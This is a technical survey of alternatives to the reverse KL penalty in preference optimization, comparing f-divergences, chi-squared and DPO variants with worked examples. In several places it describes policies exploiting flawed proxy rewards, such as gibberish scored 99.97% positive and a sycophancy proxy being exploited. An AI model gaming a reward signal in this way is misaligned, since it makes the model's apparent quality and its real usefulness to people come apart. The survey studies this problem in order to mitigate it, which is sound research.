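# Alternatives to the reverse KL penalty in preference optimization

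## Preference optimization and the reverse KL penalty

Preference optimization tunes a language model to give responses people prefer. Developers collect comparisons between pairs of responses, fit a numerical reward to them, and train the model to score well on that reward. Because the reward only estimates what people want, most methods also subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The standard penalty is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Researchers have tried replacing it with other divergences and supplementing it with likelihood terms, entropy bonuses, and constraints on what the model's behavior leads to.

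The field's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. A *policy*, written π, is a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model that tuning starts from, usually one already fine-tuned on example responses. The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximizes, and the *true reward* is the quality that score is meant to measure. *Overoptimization* occurs when the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

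### From comparisons to a proxy reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a response y_w that a labeler preferred and a response y_l that the labeler rejected. In the pipeline that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, the reference policy generates both responses. To turn choices into numbers they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for predicting the winner of a paired contest. It assigns each response a reward r(x, y) and gives the probability that a labeler prefers y₁ to y₂ as

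exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean a coin flip, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gap counts: adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction.

The reward model is a neural network, often the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs.

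The comparisons determine the reward only for responses like those the labelers saw, which are the ones the reference policy tends to produce. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give a simple example. With n preference pairs, the reference policy gives an ordinary response probability 1/2 and each of two rare responses probability 1/(2n). A fourth response, with reward 0, has the remaining probability. The ordinary response has reward 1/2. One rare response has reward 1 and the other 0, and the two candidate reward functions differ only in which rare response gets which reward. For large n, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in any pair. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the fitting procedure may choose the wrong one.

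Errors of this kind hardly show up in ordinary accuracy checks. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze a base model that produces bad outputs with probability ε. The true reward of a bad output is −1, the proxy gives it γ, and both give every other output 0. On the base model's own samples, the proxy's mean squared error is ε(1 + γ)². With ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, the error is 0.04, low enough to make the proxy look like a decent reward model. Labeling more of the base model's samples corrects the proxy slowly. If each label corrects only its own output, removing the error takes more than roughly N/ε labels, where N is the number of distinct bad outputs. In their experiments on clinical notes and on a sycophancy task, recalibrating the proxy with labels on base-model samples did not stop it from being exploited.

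### The penalized objective and its solution

Maximizing such a reward without a penalty quickly goes wrong. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tuned GPT-2 models to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Without a penalty, the policy produced the same string of gibberish for three different passages, and the sentiment classifier that supplied the reward rated it 99.97% positive. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, only made the gibberish more varied.

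Their remedy was to subtract β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the reward of each sampled response. On average over the policy's samples this amounts to β times the reverse KL divergence, so training maximizes

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref), where KL(π || π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues expected the penalty to act as an entropy bonus, keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and keep the text coherent and on topic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this objective as the typical one. Implementations usually penalize each token of a response according to its own change in log-probability and add the reward model's score at the end.

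The objective has an exact solution. Define the target distribution

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r and substituting the result into the objective gives

β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π_r).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π_r.

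Tuning therefore multiplies each response's probability by a factor that is exponential in its reward, and small changes in β have large effects. Take the model with rare bad outputs again, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 1. At β = 1 the optimal policy produces bad outputs 2.7% of the time, at β = 0.2 it produces them 60% of the time, and at β = 0.1 the figure is 99.6%. (Dandapanthula and colleagues write β for the reciprocal of the coefficient used here.)

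*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human labelers to measure how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from the reference policy. The gold score first rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, which suggests that in this setup the penalty had little benefit over stopping training earlier.

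Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the useful KL budget to the number of comparisons. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Raising K beyond about log M therefore adds no further gain and risks overoptimization, and squaring the number of comparisons only doubles the useful budget. They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and it fitted closely (R² of 97% to 99%).

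Changing β cannot correct the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a wrong proxy by limiting how far the policy moves. The paper also notes that some recent large-scale reasoning training runs, including one with rule-based rewards, succeeded without a KL term.

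### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues used the exponential solution in reverse. Instead of computing the best policy for a given reward, they asked which reward would make a given policy the best one:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses and expensive to estimate. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between rewards, so it cancels. With the trainable policy π in place of π_r, the reward model's loss turns into a loss on the policy:

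L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))],

where the average runs over the preference pairs. This is direct preference optimization (DPO). It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each update raises the likelihood of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with more weight on pairs that the policy's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), puts in the wrong order.

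Direct preference optimization keeps the reverse KL penalty, which enters implicitly through the reference policy, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. Overoptimization also still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) treated win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward and found that they follow the curve d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. When both constants are positive, the curve rises and then falls, like the one from classical training with a reward model.

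### Density ratios, divergences and coverage

Reverse KL and its closest alternatives all depend on the *density ratio* u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). A ratio of 10 means that tuning made the response ten times as likely. An *f-divergence* is the average of f(u) over responses drawn from the reference policy, for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Reverse KL uses f(u) = u log u, *forward KL*, KL(π_ref || π), uses f(u) = −log u, and the *chi-squared divergence* uses f(u) = (u − 1)²/2. The *coverage coefficient* is the average of u over the tuned policy's responses. A low value means that data from the reference policy cover the tuned policy well.

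Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%. One tuned policy makes the rare response more likely, changing the probabilities to 50%, 40% and 10%. Another almost eliminates one of the common responses, changing them to 98%, 1% and 1%.

| Quantity | Rare response inflated | Common response nearly lost |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 10 | 1.96 |
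| Reverse KL | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Forward KL | 0.08 | 1.57 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Coverage coefficient | 1.83 | 1.93 |

Forward KL is sensitive mainly to the lost response because it averages over the reference policy's responses. If the first response had absorbed all of the second one's probability, forward KL would be infinite, while reverse KL would still be below 0.7. The chi-squared divergence is about equal for the two changes, whereas reverse KL is a quarter as large for the inflated rare response as for the lost one.

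Papers define the chi-squared divergence and coverage differently. Huang, Zhan and colleagues include a factor of one half in the divergence, so coverage equals one plus twice the divergence. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, omit this factor, which doubles the divergence. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) defines coverage as the square root of one plus the chi-squared divergence. It compares joint distributions of prompts and responses, so changes in the prompts also affect coverage.

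### What critics hold against reverse KL

The criticism most closely related to overoptimization is that reverse KL penalizes rare responses with overrated rewards too weakly. It averages the log of the density ratio u over the policy's samples, whereas coverage averages u itself. For a response that has become 1,000 times as likely, log u is 6.9 and u is 1,000. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under reverse KL can have density ratios as large as exp(R/β). In the four-response example of Huang, Zhan and colleagues, if the fitted reward is the wrong one, DPO with β = 1/(2 log n) gives the worthless rare response as much probability as the ordinary one, and smaller values of β give it more. More data does not help, because the rare response becomes rarer at the same pace. Critics concerned with this problem look for a penalty that grows faster with u, such as chi-squared.

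Reverse KL is also criticized for reducing diversity. Wang and colleagues attribute this loss to its "mode-seeking" character, its tendency to favor policies that concentrate on a few kinds of response. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the penalty applies to samples that are unlikely under the reference policy, but not to valid responses that the tuned policy has stopped producing. Yet Rafailov and colleagues credit the same penalty with maintaining diversity. These views are compatible because they use different baselines. Reverse KL preserves more variety than no penalty does, but it may preserve less than a penalty that averages over the reference policy's responses.

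It is also unclear how much the reverse KL divergence contributes to collapse. The exponential solution never drops a response entirely, and it keeps the reference proportions among responses with equal rewards. However, it magnifies small reward gaps. At β = 0.02, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 148. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing expected reward, which the KL term opposes.

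Training may also stall long before it reaches the solution. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, on a problem where the base model gives an optimal response with probability at least 1/6. During training, the probability of that response becomes exponentially small even as the expected reward rises. This happens with exact gradients and with a KL penalty toward the base model. The penalty must be weak to permit a near-optimal reward, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after this probability has become very small. The paper calls this "coverage collapse", but it defines response coverage as the expected number of samples needed to draw an optimal response, not as the coverage coefficient defined above.

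Another complaint is that the usual penalty compares the two policies one action at a time, which can understate differences that build up over many steps. If an irreversible mistake has a 0.1% chance at each step under the reference policy and a 1% chance under the tuned one, the reverse KL per step is only 0.014. Over 100 steps, however, the chance of making the mistake is about 10% under the reference policy and 63% under the tuned one. Laidlaw and colleagues show a similar effect in a simulator of diabetes patients, using a proxy reward that emphasizes the cost of insulin. A policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy stays close to it in its actions, but typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. They propose penalizing differences in the *occupancy measure*, the discounted distribution of states and actions that a policy visits. For a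 chatbot that gives a single reply, the whole reply counts as one action, so the two kinds of penalty are the same.

### Two meanings of changing the divergence

Reverse KL appears twice in the derivation of the exponential solution. It is the penalty that keeps π close to π_ref, and training also reduces the reverse KL between π and the target distribution π_r. Papers on "other divergences" may replace reverse KL in either role.

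Replacing the penalty changes which policy is optimal, but replacing the distance to a fixed target does not, because a policy flexible enough to reproduce the target exactly would minimize any of these divergences. The choice of distance still matters because real training falls short of the target, and the divergence determines which errors are penalized most.

Wang and colleagues change the penalty within DPO. They contrast this with the work of Go and colleagues (2023), who minimize an f-divergence to a target distribution that the user must specify and whose normalizing constant the method must estimate. The idea of matching a target distribution is older. Korbak's 2024 thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, draws on two papers from 2022, one that presents KL-penalized reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference and one that relates reinforcement learning to distribution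 matching. In the Bayesian interpretation, π_ref is the prior and the target distribution is the posterior.

"Using forward KL" can mean two things. It can mean adding a penalty that averages over the reference policy's responses, which discourages the tuned policy from giving any of them very low probability, whether they are good or bad. Forward KL can also be used to match a target, and the average is then over the target's responses, which the reward has already reweighted.

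## How the choice of divergence changes the optimal policy

Replacing reverse KL with another f-divergence changes the exponential in the optimal policy to the inverse of f'. The derivative f' is called the *link function*. Its growth at large density ratios determines how much tuning can raise the probability of a rare response, and its behavior near zero determines whether tuning can reduce a response's probability to zero.

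### The general solution

For a single prompt, the penalized objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f(u(y)), where u(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y)

and both sums run over all responses. The probabilities π(y) must add up to one, and none may be negative. Wang and colleagues handle these constraints with Lagrange multipliers: a number λ for the sum, and a number μ(y) ≥ 0 for each response. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

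r(y) − β f'(u(y)) − λ + μ(y) = 0.

If every response keeps some probability, all the μ(y) are zero, and the density ratio is

u(y) = (f')⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β).

The constant λ is the same for every response to the prompt and is set so that the probabilities add up to one. For reverse KL, *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) gives a closed form, which is λ = β(log Z − 1) in the notation used here. Substituting it gives the exponential solution. λ can be moved outside the inverse function and written as a division by Z only when that function is exponential. Wang and colleagues begin with a general formula that divides by Z, but that formula holds only for reverse KL, and their theorem relies on the version with λ inside.

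Most other divergences require a numerical search for λ. *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025) describes one that starts from two bounds. At the lower bound, the response with the highest reward would alone have probability one, so the total probability is at least one. At the upper bound, that response would have a density ratio of 1 and all others would have lower ratios, so the total is at most one. Repeatedly halving the interval between the bounds finds λ. The search works for a short list of candidates but not for all the texts a language model could write. DPO-style methods avoid the search because λ cancels, just as log Z does in DPO.

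A prompt with three possible responses shows what the formula does:

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| Overrated | 0.01 | 3 | 0 |

The chi-squared divergence has f'(u) = u − 1, so the optimal density ratio is u = 1 + (r − λ)/β. Density ratios average to one under the reference policy, so λ equals the reference policy's average proxy reward, 0.12. At β = 0.5 the three ratios are 0.76, 2.76 and 6.76. The optimal policy gives the common response a probability of 68.4%, the good one 24.8% and the overrated one 6.8%.

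### When a response can fall to zero

The multiplier μ(y) can be positive only when the policy gives the response y zero probability. This follows from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which characterize an optimum under inequality constraints and require μ(y)π(y) = 0. For any response with positive probability, μ(y) is therefore zero and has no effect on the solution.

Suppose f'(u) falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero. Restoring a trace of probability to an eliminated response would then reduce the penalty at an unlimited rate, and no finite difference in reward could outweigh that. So every response that the reference policy can produce keeps some probability, every μ(y) is zero, and

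r(y) = β f'(u(y)) + λ

holds for all of them. Wang and colleagues state the condition as zero lying outside the domain of f'. When it holds, two density ratios are enough to recover the reward gap between two responses, which is what a DPO-style loss needs.

Pure chi-squared fails the test because f'(0) = −1. In the three-response example, the probability of the common response reaches zero at β = 0.12 and stays there for every smaller β, even though the reference policy gives that response 90% of the time. At β = 0.1 the policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0%, 72% and 28%, with λ = 0.3 and a multiplier of 0.2 on the common response. The link function then implies a reward gap of 0.8 between the good and common responses, but the real gap is 1. Any reward below 0.2 for the common response would produce the same policy, so the policy no longer determines that reward.

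The optimum itself still exists. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, give a formula that covers both cases: the density ratio is zero whenever (r − λ)/β is at or below the limit of f' at zero, and otherwise the inverse formula applies. For chi-squared this means u = max(0, 1 + (r − λ)/β). (They omit the factor of one half from the divergence, so their formula has 2β in place of β.)

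Total variation, with f(u) = |u − 1|/2, has two problems. Its derivative is finite at zero, and the derivative has no inverse because it takes only the values −1/2 and 1/2. Moving probability from one response to another adds β per unit to the penalty, however much has already moved. The optimal policy therefore shifts all of a response's probability to the highest-reward response if the reward gap exceeds β, and none if it is smaller. In the example, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 puts 100% of its probability on the overrated response.

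Huang and colleagues fix the chi-squared penalty by adding reverse KL to it. The logarithm in the KL term falls to minus infinity as the ratio of policy to reference probability approaches zero, which keeps the ratio positive. The chi-squared term still dominates when the ratio is large. Their guarantee for χPO, the training method that uses this *mixed chi-squared* penalty, holds for any positive weight on the KL term up to one.

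### Six divergences side by side

In the table below, s is (r − λ)/β. The last column gives the sensitivity, 1/(u f''(u)), which is the percentage change in the density ratio per 0.01 increase in s, with λ held fixed.

| Divergence | f(u) | f'(u) | Inverse of f' at s | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | exp(s − 1) | 1 |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | −1/s, for s < 0 | u |
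| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | eˢ/(2 − eˢ), for s < log 2 | 1 + u |
| Alpha, 0 < α < 1 | (u^(1−α) − (1 − α)u − α)/(α(α − 1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α | (1 − αs)^(−1/α), for s < 1/α | u^α |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)²/2 | u − 1 | max(0, 1 + s) | 1/u |
| Mixed chi-squared | (u − 1)²/2 + u log u | u + log u | W(eˢ) | 1/(1 + u) |

W is the Lambert function, so W(z) is the number w for which w·eʷ = z. Huang and colleagues show that W(eˢ) behaves like eˢ when s is negative and grows in proportion to s when s is large. The mixed penalty therefore acts much like reverse KL on responses that lose probability and much like chi-squared on those that gain it.

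Adding a constant to f' does not change the optimal policy, because λ absorbs it, but multiplying f by a constant has the same effect as rescaling β. The Jensen–Shannon entry is twice the usual definition of that divergence. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) omits the factor of one half used here in both chi-squared rows, so its mixed penalty has the link function log u + 2u − 1.

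The alpha family connects several of the divergences in the other rows. It approaches reverse KL as α approaches 0 and forward KL as α approaches 1, and extending the formula to α = −1 gives chi-squared. Divergences in this family can eliminate a response when α is negative, because f' is finite at zero, but not when α is 0 or greater, because f' is then infinite at zero. Reverse KL is therefore the boundary case. *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026) derives the same boundary from the KKT conditions for a different problem, choosing actions when information is costly, though it numbers the family differently, with reverse KL at −1.

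### How far a rare response can rise

The growth of f' at large u limits inflation. Since density ratios average to one under the reference policy, at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less. Comparing any other response with that one shows that

β(f'(u) − f'(1)) ≤ R,

where R is the range of the proxy reward. Under reverse KL this allows ratios up to exp(R/β). Under chi-squared and mixed chi-squared the limit is 1 + R/β, and Huang and colleagues prove that for the mixed penalty this is tight up to constant factors. With R = 3 and β = 0.5, the limits are 403 and 7.

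For forward KL, f'(u) − f'(1) equals 1 − 1/u, which stays below 1. If β is no larger than R, the inequality therefore doesn't limit the ratio, which can approach its largest possible value, 1/π_ref(y). Jensen–Shannon has the same weakness because f'(u) − f'(1) stays below log 2, so the inequality sets no limit when β is at or below about 1.44R.

The difference is largest for very rare responses. Suppose the overrated response's reference probability is reduced to one in a million, and the common response gains the difference. At β = 0.5, chi-squared gives the overrated response 0.0007%, reverse KL gives it 0.03%, and forward KL gives it 83%. Forward KL would give it the same share if its reference probability were exactly zero. *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* explains that, on the forward-KL side of the alpha family, the divergence adds no marginal penalty for an action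 with zero reference probability, so the action can receive probability if its reward is high enough.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves a related result for a fixed divergence budget instead of a fixed β. If a response has reference probability δ, the highest probability that a policy within the budget can give it scales as √δ under chi-squared and as 1/log(1/δ) under reverse KL. With a budget of 1 and δ equal to one in a million, the maxima are about 0.1% and 9.5%. Forward KL with the same budget permits 63%, almost regardless of δ. (Russo omits the factor of one half from chi-squared and uses the names "forward" and "reverse" KL the other way round.)

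Russo also shows that fine-tuning a model on its own successful outputs, a common practice, leads to a chi-squared solution without anyone choosing that penalty. If the model imitates these outputs exactly, each response's probability is multiplied by its own success rate divided by the overall success rate V, which gives the chi-squared optimum with β = V. The method makes conservative updates, which sometimes barely improve the model. If a model chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round raises overall success from 50% to 50.005%, while always choosing the better option would reach 50.5%.

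Sensitivity to reward errors follows the same pattern. If a response is ten times as likely as under the reference policy, its probability reacts ten times as strongly to a small error in its reward under forward KL as under reverse KL, and a tenth as strongly under chi-squared. Wu and colleagues use the largest value of this sensitivity as a multiplier in their regret bound for an algorithm that collects preferences as it learns. The multiplier is 1 for reverse KL, less than 1 for mixed chi-squared and at least 1 for forward KL. In simulations with ten possible actions, mixed chi-squared also left a smaller gap to the optimum than reverse KL did. However, each gap is measured on that divergence's own penalized objective, so the result shows how quickly the algorithm finds the optimal policy, not how good that policy is.

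Chiang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training*, reach a similar view of forward KL from the training updates of image generators. Their method subtracts a multiple of f'(u) from each sampled token's advantage, which measures how much better than average the sample scored. For forward KL, f'(u) = −1/u is always negative, so the subtraction raises the advantage even of tokens that the policy already produces too often. They call forward KL an overly weak regularizer and place Jensen–Shannon between the two KL divergences. Part of this ordering comes from additive constants in f', which cancel on average. When each f' is shifted to equal zero at u = 1, its value at u = 10 is 2.3 for reverse KL, 0.9 for forward KL, 0.6 for Jensen–Shannon and 9 for chi-squared. Forward KL is still weaker than reverse KL, but at the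 same coefficient Jensen–Shannon is the weakest of the four.

### Equal β is not an equal comparison

The next table compares the divergences on the original three responses, first with β = 0.5 for all of them, and then with a separate β for each, chosen so that the optimal policy has a proxy reward of 0.451. This is the proxy reward of the optimal policy under chi-squared at β = 0.5. The reference policy's true reward is 0.09.

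| Divergence | Overrated response at β = 0.5 | True reward at β = 0.5 | β for proxy reward 0.451 | Overrated response at that β | True reward at that β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 6.8% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 6.8% | 0.25 |
| Mixed chi-squared | 5.1% | 0.18 | 0.34 | 7.4% | 0.23 |
| Reverse KL | 72% | 0.12 | 1.23 | 9.5% | 0.17 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 99.6% | 0.002 | 4.36 | 10.9% | 0.12 |
| Forward KL | 83% | 0.02 | 2.80 | 11.3% | 0.11 |

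At equal β, chi-squared appears to cut exploitation by a factor of ten compared with reverse KL, but at equal proxy reward it cuts exploitation only from 9.5% to 6.8%. Most of the apparent advantage came from a stronger penalty, which reverse KL with a larger β would also have provided. Experiments that give every divergence the same β therefore compare different strengths of regularization as well as different penalty shapes. Wang and colleagues did this with their DPO variants on movie reviews, using β = 0.1 throughout.

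Comparing the penalties at the same β can also make chi-squared look too conservative. If the proxy were right and the rare response had a true reward of 3, the reverse KL policy at β = 0.5 would get a true reward of 2.28, and the chi-squared policy only 0.45.

Chi-squared still has some advantage after retuning. The policies in the last columns have the same proxy reward, but the chi-squared policy gets more of it from the good response and less from the overrated one. This difference requires a moderately rewarded alternative. With only two responses of unequal reward, policies with the same proxy reward would be identical, whatever the divergence.

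Forward KL guards against dropping responses but not against inflating them. At β = 0.1 it still gives the common response 3%, while reverse KL gives it about eight chances in a trillion and chi-squared gives it none. But forward KL also gives the overrated response 96.5%. The retuned policies differ in the same direction but by less, with the common response keeping 78% under forward KL, 74% under reverse KL and 68% under chi-squared.

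The optimal policies differ less when the penalty is strong. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) shows that the solution for any f-divergence then approaches the linear chi-squared solution, because chi-squared is the quadratic approximation of every f-divergence around u = 1. At β = 10, the overrated response gets 1.29% under chi-squared, 1.33% under reverse KL and 1.40% under forward KL. Jensen–Shannon needs a β twice as large to match them, because its curvature at u = 1 is half theirs, and mixed chi-squared needs a β half as large.

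No divergence helps when the penalty is very weak. In this example, a policy can earn a proxy reward of 2 only by giving the overrated response at least half its probability. Even with the chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on that response once β falls to 0.02.

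## When a divergence penalty bounds the damage from reward errors

Limiting how far tuning can raise a response's probability is useful only if it also limits the loss of true reward, and whether it does depends on both the divergence and the reward errors. The reward error e(y) is the proxy reward of a response y minus its true reward, so it is positive for overrated responses. The proxy overstates the tuned policy's true reward by the average of e over that policy's responses. Labels on reference responses measure e only under the reference policy, so a guarantee has to use that measurement to bound the average of e under the tuned policy.

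### The chi-squared bound

An average over the tuned policy's responses equals an average over the reference policy's responses weighted by the density ratio u. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

E_π[e] = E_ref[u·e] ≤ √(E_ref[u²]) · √(E_ref[e²]).

Let χ² be the average of (u − 1)² under the reference policy, without the factor of one half. Because u averages to one, E_ref[u²] equals 1 + χ², which is also the coverage coefficient. Therefore

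E_π[e] ≤ √((1 + χ²) · E_ref[e²]).

In the earlier example with a common, a good and an overrated response, only the overrated response has a reward error. The error is 3, and the reference policy gives that response 1% of the time, so the mean squared error is 0.09. For the optimal chi-squared policy at β = 0.5, 1 + χ² is 1.66, the bound is 0.39 and the actual average error is 0.20. For the reverse KL policy at the same β, 1 + χ² is 52, the bound is 2.17 and the actual average error is 2.16. The bound is almost exact for the reverse KL policy because the only large density ratio belongs to the response with the error.

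An error shared by every response to a prompt changes no optimal policy, and preference data cannot reveal it. Subtracting the average error first gives a version that ignores it:

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ √(χ² · Var_ref(e)).

This lowers the bound for the chi-squared policy from 0.39 to 0.27.

Huang and colleagues argue for chi-squared because its value shows how well the accuracy of a reward model trained on reference data transfers to another policy. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) also uses chi-squared in a regret bound for methods that leave the model unchanged, generate several responses and select one with a reward model. In that bound, √(1 + χ²) times the root mean squared error counts against the gain in proxy reward. Laidlaw and colleagues use a related inequality for occupancy measures in their theorem on correlated proxies.

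The inequality also explains why subtracting a chi-squared penalty is a form of pessimism. For any β > 0,

√((1 + χ²) · E_ref[e²]) ≤ (β/2)(1 + χ²) + E_ref[e²]/(2β),

because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. The proxy reward minus (β/2)χ², which is the chi-squared penalty of the earlier examples, is therefore a low estimate of the true reward, up to a constant. Suppose training finds the policy π̂ that maximizes this estimate. Applying the inequality to π̂ and to any other policy π′ gives

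J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ βC(π′) + E_ref[e²]/β,

where J is the true reward, with no penalty subtracted, and C is the coverage coefficient. The best β makes the right side 2√(C(π′) · E_ref[e²]). If the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n with n comparisons, the shortfall scales as √(C(π′)/n), as it does in Huang and colleagues' theorem for χPO.

The guarantee is informative only for policies that the reference data cover well. In the three-response example, the policy that always gives the good response has a coverage coefficient of 11, and the bound on its shortfall is 2, which is more than the range of the true reward.

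### The KL bound

The reverse KL counterpart follows from the exact solution of the penalized objective, whose maximum is β log Z. Putting the error e in place of the reward gives, for every policy and every β > 0,

E_π[e] ≤ β KL(π || π_ref) + β log E_ref[exp(e/β)].

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Its last term replaces the mean squared error with an exponential moment, the average of exp(e/β), which must be finite for at least one β. If the errors are normally distributed under the reference policy with mean zero and standard deviation s, the best β gives the bound s√(2 KL).

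Even when both bounds apply, the χ² bound is much lower than the KL bound for rare errors. If an error of size 1 affects one reference response in a million, the average error is at most 0.0014 under a χ² divergence of 1, compared with 0.12 under a KL divergence of 1. Both bounds are close to the exact maxima from Russo's analysis.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of values above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. All its exponential moments are then infinite, so the Donsker–Varadhan bound is useless.

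Suppose the chance under the reference policy of an error above t is t⁻³ for every t ≥ 1. The errors average 1.5, their mean square is 3, and their variance is 0.75. Now change the policy so that errors above t have total probability 1/(log t)², keeping the relative probabilities the same on each side of the threshold. The KL divergence is at most about

(1/(log t)²) · log(t³/(log t)²) < 3/log t,

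which vanishes as t grows. Errors above t average 1.5t, so these responses add 1.5t/(log t)² to the average error, and that grows without limit. Meanwhile χ² grows roughly as t³/(log t)⁴.

| Threshold t | Probability beyond t | Reverse KL | Average error | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 0.46 | 8.5 | 2,200 |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.26 | 178 | 1.4 × 10⁸ |
| 100 million | 0.29% | 0.14 | 442,000 | 8.7 × 10¹⁸ |

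If these changes to the policy leave the true reward the same, the proxy reward rises by as much as the error. A limit on χ² rules out such changes. If χ² is at most 1, the average error cannot exceed 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.37, wherever the policy moves probability.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. The proof sets the probability of rewards above t to c/t. As t grows, this raises the mean by at least c in the limit. The KL divergence is about (c/t) log(1/q), where q is the tail's original probability, and it goes to zero because log(1/q) grows more slowly than t when the tail is heavy.

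Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models by reweighting complete responses by their reward alone, then deriving the token probabilities that produce the new distribution. If the true reward has a light tail, its average must approach the reference policy's average as the KL divergence goes to zero. The proxy reward can therefore become arbitrarily high with no improvement in the true reward. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart".

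The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the proxy reward and the KL divergence would keep growing with a fixed β. They consider the failure more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a target value. Bounding the reward prevents this failure, but clipping can misrepresent the goal. For example, a trading system with clipped rewards would receive no additional reward for gains beyond the upper limit and no additional penalty for losses beyond the lower one.

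A light tail alone does not guarantee good results either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit when the error and the true reward are independent, both have light tails and the true reward has no upper bound. Without independence, this can fail. In one of their counterexamples, the errors average zero at every level of true reward but vary only when the true reward is moderate. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then mostly selects large errors, and the true reward stays bounded.

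### Tests of reward models

Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. The distributions of Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked approximately normal. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous.

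Random samples reveal little about extreme values, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. Llama was extremely unlikely to produce the best sequence they found, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and gain only about 0.026 in average reward. In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, a policy can gain a large reward with little KL divergence.

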